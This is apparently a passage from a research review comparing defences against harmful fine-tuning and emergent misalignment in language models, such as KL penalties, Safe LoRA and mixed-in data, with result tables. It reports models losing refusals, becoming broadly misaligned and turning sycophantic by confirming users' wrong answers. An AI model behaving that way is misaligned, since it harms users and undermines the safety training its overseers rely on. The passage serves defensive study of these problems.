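SN-Tune left all six models less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 54.4%. Perhaps the remaining weights moved more to compensate. Freezing well-chosen individual weights worked much better, and rotating the coordinates improved on that only slightly. Limits on weight change can preserve refusal, but only some choices of weights or directions do so without greatly reducing performance on the new task.

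### Comparing the limits on the same task

In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared limits on changes to outputs, internal features and weights. They measured emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one subject to many others, rather than refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on insecure code or subtly harmful advice about law, medicine or security.

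They compared four kinds of protection:

- a KL penalty towards the original model, calculated on the fine-tuning data
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations (feature penalty)
- Safe LoRA, in its faster version
- mixing in 5% extra data with ordinary, harmless answers

The first four columns of figures give the share of misaligned answers to 24 general questions after training on each subject. The last column gives the average share of bad answers on the subject the model trained on. Kaczér and colleagues want this last share to stay high because that means the model can still learn from the customer's data.

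| Protection | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Bad answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Feature penalty | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% | 36.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.2% | 19.7% | 5.8% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Mixed-in data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 35.5% |

The KL penalty, which limits output change, cut broad misalignment by 92% on average, while Safe LoRA, which limits weight change, cut it by only 45%. Both suppressed learning of the training subject by about the same amount. Safe LoRA is only one way of restricting the weights, though, and a better-chosen restriction might do as well as the KL penalty.

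The feature penalty changed neither broad misalignment nor learning, even when Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold. The penalty was probably too weak to restrict anything even at its strongest, so this result doesn't show that limiting internal change is useless.

Making the KL penalty stronger exposes a trade-off. These are the results for medical advice, with one run at each strength:

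| Strength of the KL penalty (λ) | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

A weak penalty halved broad misalignment without reducing what the model learned about the subject it was fine-tuned on, while a strong penalty removed broad misalignment mainly because the model hardly learned anything.

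The same problem affects harmless tasks that require unfamiliar behaviour. In one test, the model had to do arithmetic with some operators swapped, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on three versions of this task to 30–38%. With the KL penalty at 0.1, accuracy stayed at its pre-training level of 0% or 1%, while Safe LoRA and mixed-in data allowed nearly normal learning. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where accuracy rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it.

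In reinforcement learning on school maths, how much the penalty hindered learning depended on its strength. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a weak one, but fell to 61% with the strongest. This experiment comes from a 2026 revision of the study, which also improved the mixed-in data by selecting more useful examples and removing refusals. With 50% extra data of this kind, broad misalignment was below 0.3% for all four subjects, and the model learned its training subject as well as before. Protection therefore does not require an explicit limit on output change.

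### Where the limit applies

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and harmful medical advice, but calculated the KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of good behaviour. The other methods could use the same examples, so the comparison is fairly direct. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the medical task and preserving good behaviour elsewhere. Safe LoRA did worse. Simply adding the examples to the training data slightly reduced general alignment, and giving them more weight helped only while making the model worse at the medical task.

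This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, who got good results from adding about 270 examples. The variety of the data probably explains the difference. Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a broad collection of instructions, and Azarbal and colleagues also did better when they switched to a more diverse set.

The two approaches are also less distinct than they look. If the added answers come from the aligned model itself, training on them minimises, on average,

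KL(aligned‖fine-tuned) + a constant

on those prompts. Mixing in a model's own answers is therefore a limit on output change in another form. A commenter on *Selective Generalization* made much the same point and was surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. In the revised study by Kaczér and colleagues, 5% of the model's own answers protected it about as well as the same amount of data from elsewhere.

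Azarbal and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. They trained Gemma-2b-it on maths conversations in which the user was always right, which made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers as well. To protect against this, they used examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. Both a KL penalty and a limit on internal features looked promising, though the results varied a lot between runs. This is a better result for limits on internal change than Kaczér and colleagues got with their feature penalty.

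Safe LoRA did poorly here too. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between instruction-tuned and base weights captures refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, which instruction tuning may even weaken. They also found that examples protect best against bad behaviour on closely related subjects. To prevent sycophancy on one kind of maths, the examples had to come from that kind. A small KL on one set of prompts therefore does not guarantee safe behaviour on another.

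### Lifting the limit

The most relevant experiment for the KL account is in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026). With a KL penalty towards the original model, they trained a model to misbehave on a narrow subject while it stayed safe elsewhere. According to Kaczér and colleagues, this narrow solution had a higher loss on the training data, and a little more training without the penalty made the model broadly misaligned.

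There is a simple reason to expect this. When training with a penalty of strength λ has settled, the two forces on the weights balance:

∇(task loss) = −λ · ∇KL

If someone then removes the penalty and keeps training on the same data, nothing opposes the task gradient, which points in exactly the direction the penalty had blocked. This argument holds at any output distance.

The experiment reverses the situation that the KL account describes. The model's outputs on general questions were close to those of a *safe* model, yet an unsafe solution was still easy to reach. Similarity in outputs to one model is evidently a poor guide to which other solutions are nearby.

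A defender of the KL account could answer that the unsafe solution was also close in outputs. In the medical experiment by Kaczér and colleagues, 1.6% of general answers were misaligned with the penalty and 19.8% without it. If we sort answers only into aligned and misaligned, the divergence between the two models is 0.16 nats. The full divergence also includes differences in wording, so it could be much larger. The return of misalignment therefore neither refutes nor supports the claim that similar outputs imply a nearby solution.

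In the experiment by Soligo and colleagues, the KL penalty held back harmful behaviour, so removing it let the original training push the model towards harm. In safety training, by contrast, the penalty holds back refusal, so continuing the same training without it would, if anything, make the model refuse more. Harmful fine-tuning instead trains the model on new data, which produces its own gradient. We therefore can't infer from the quick return of broad misalignment that a KL penalty made refusal fragile.

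*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also supports the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach without a penalty. It tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none produced better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that ordinary training tends to reach the broad solution, though testing 29 schedules in one setting doesn't rule out a narrow one.

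The speed of such changes can also depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once. This effect was largely due to a difference in response length between the datasets. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A fair test of how quickly misalignment returns would therefore need to keep the form of the data constant.

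The original safe model would also need to be trained on the same data without a penalty, because it too becomes broadly misaligned quickly. In the study by Kaczér and colleagues, this took a single pass over 5,400 examples, about 340 steps. If the model trained earlier under a penalty became misaligned much sooner, this would show that the earlier training had moved its weights towards the unsafe solution while its outputs on general questions stayed almost the same. If both models took equally long, the penalty would have left the model about as fragile as the original.

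Researchers could make the same comparison for refusal with the models that Qi and colleagues protected. After training on 100 harmful examples under the limit, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused nearly as often as the original. Researchers could train this model and the original on new harmful examples without the limit and count the steps until each complied with half of the requests. They would also need to measure the KL divergence between the two on harmful prompts before this training, since similar refusal rates don't guarantee similar outputs. If the outputs matched but one model lost its refusals much sooner, output distance could not explain the difference.
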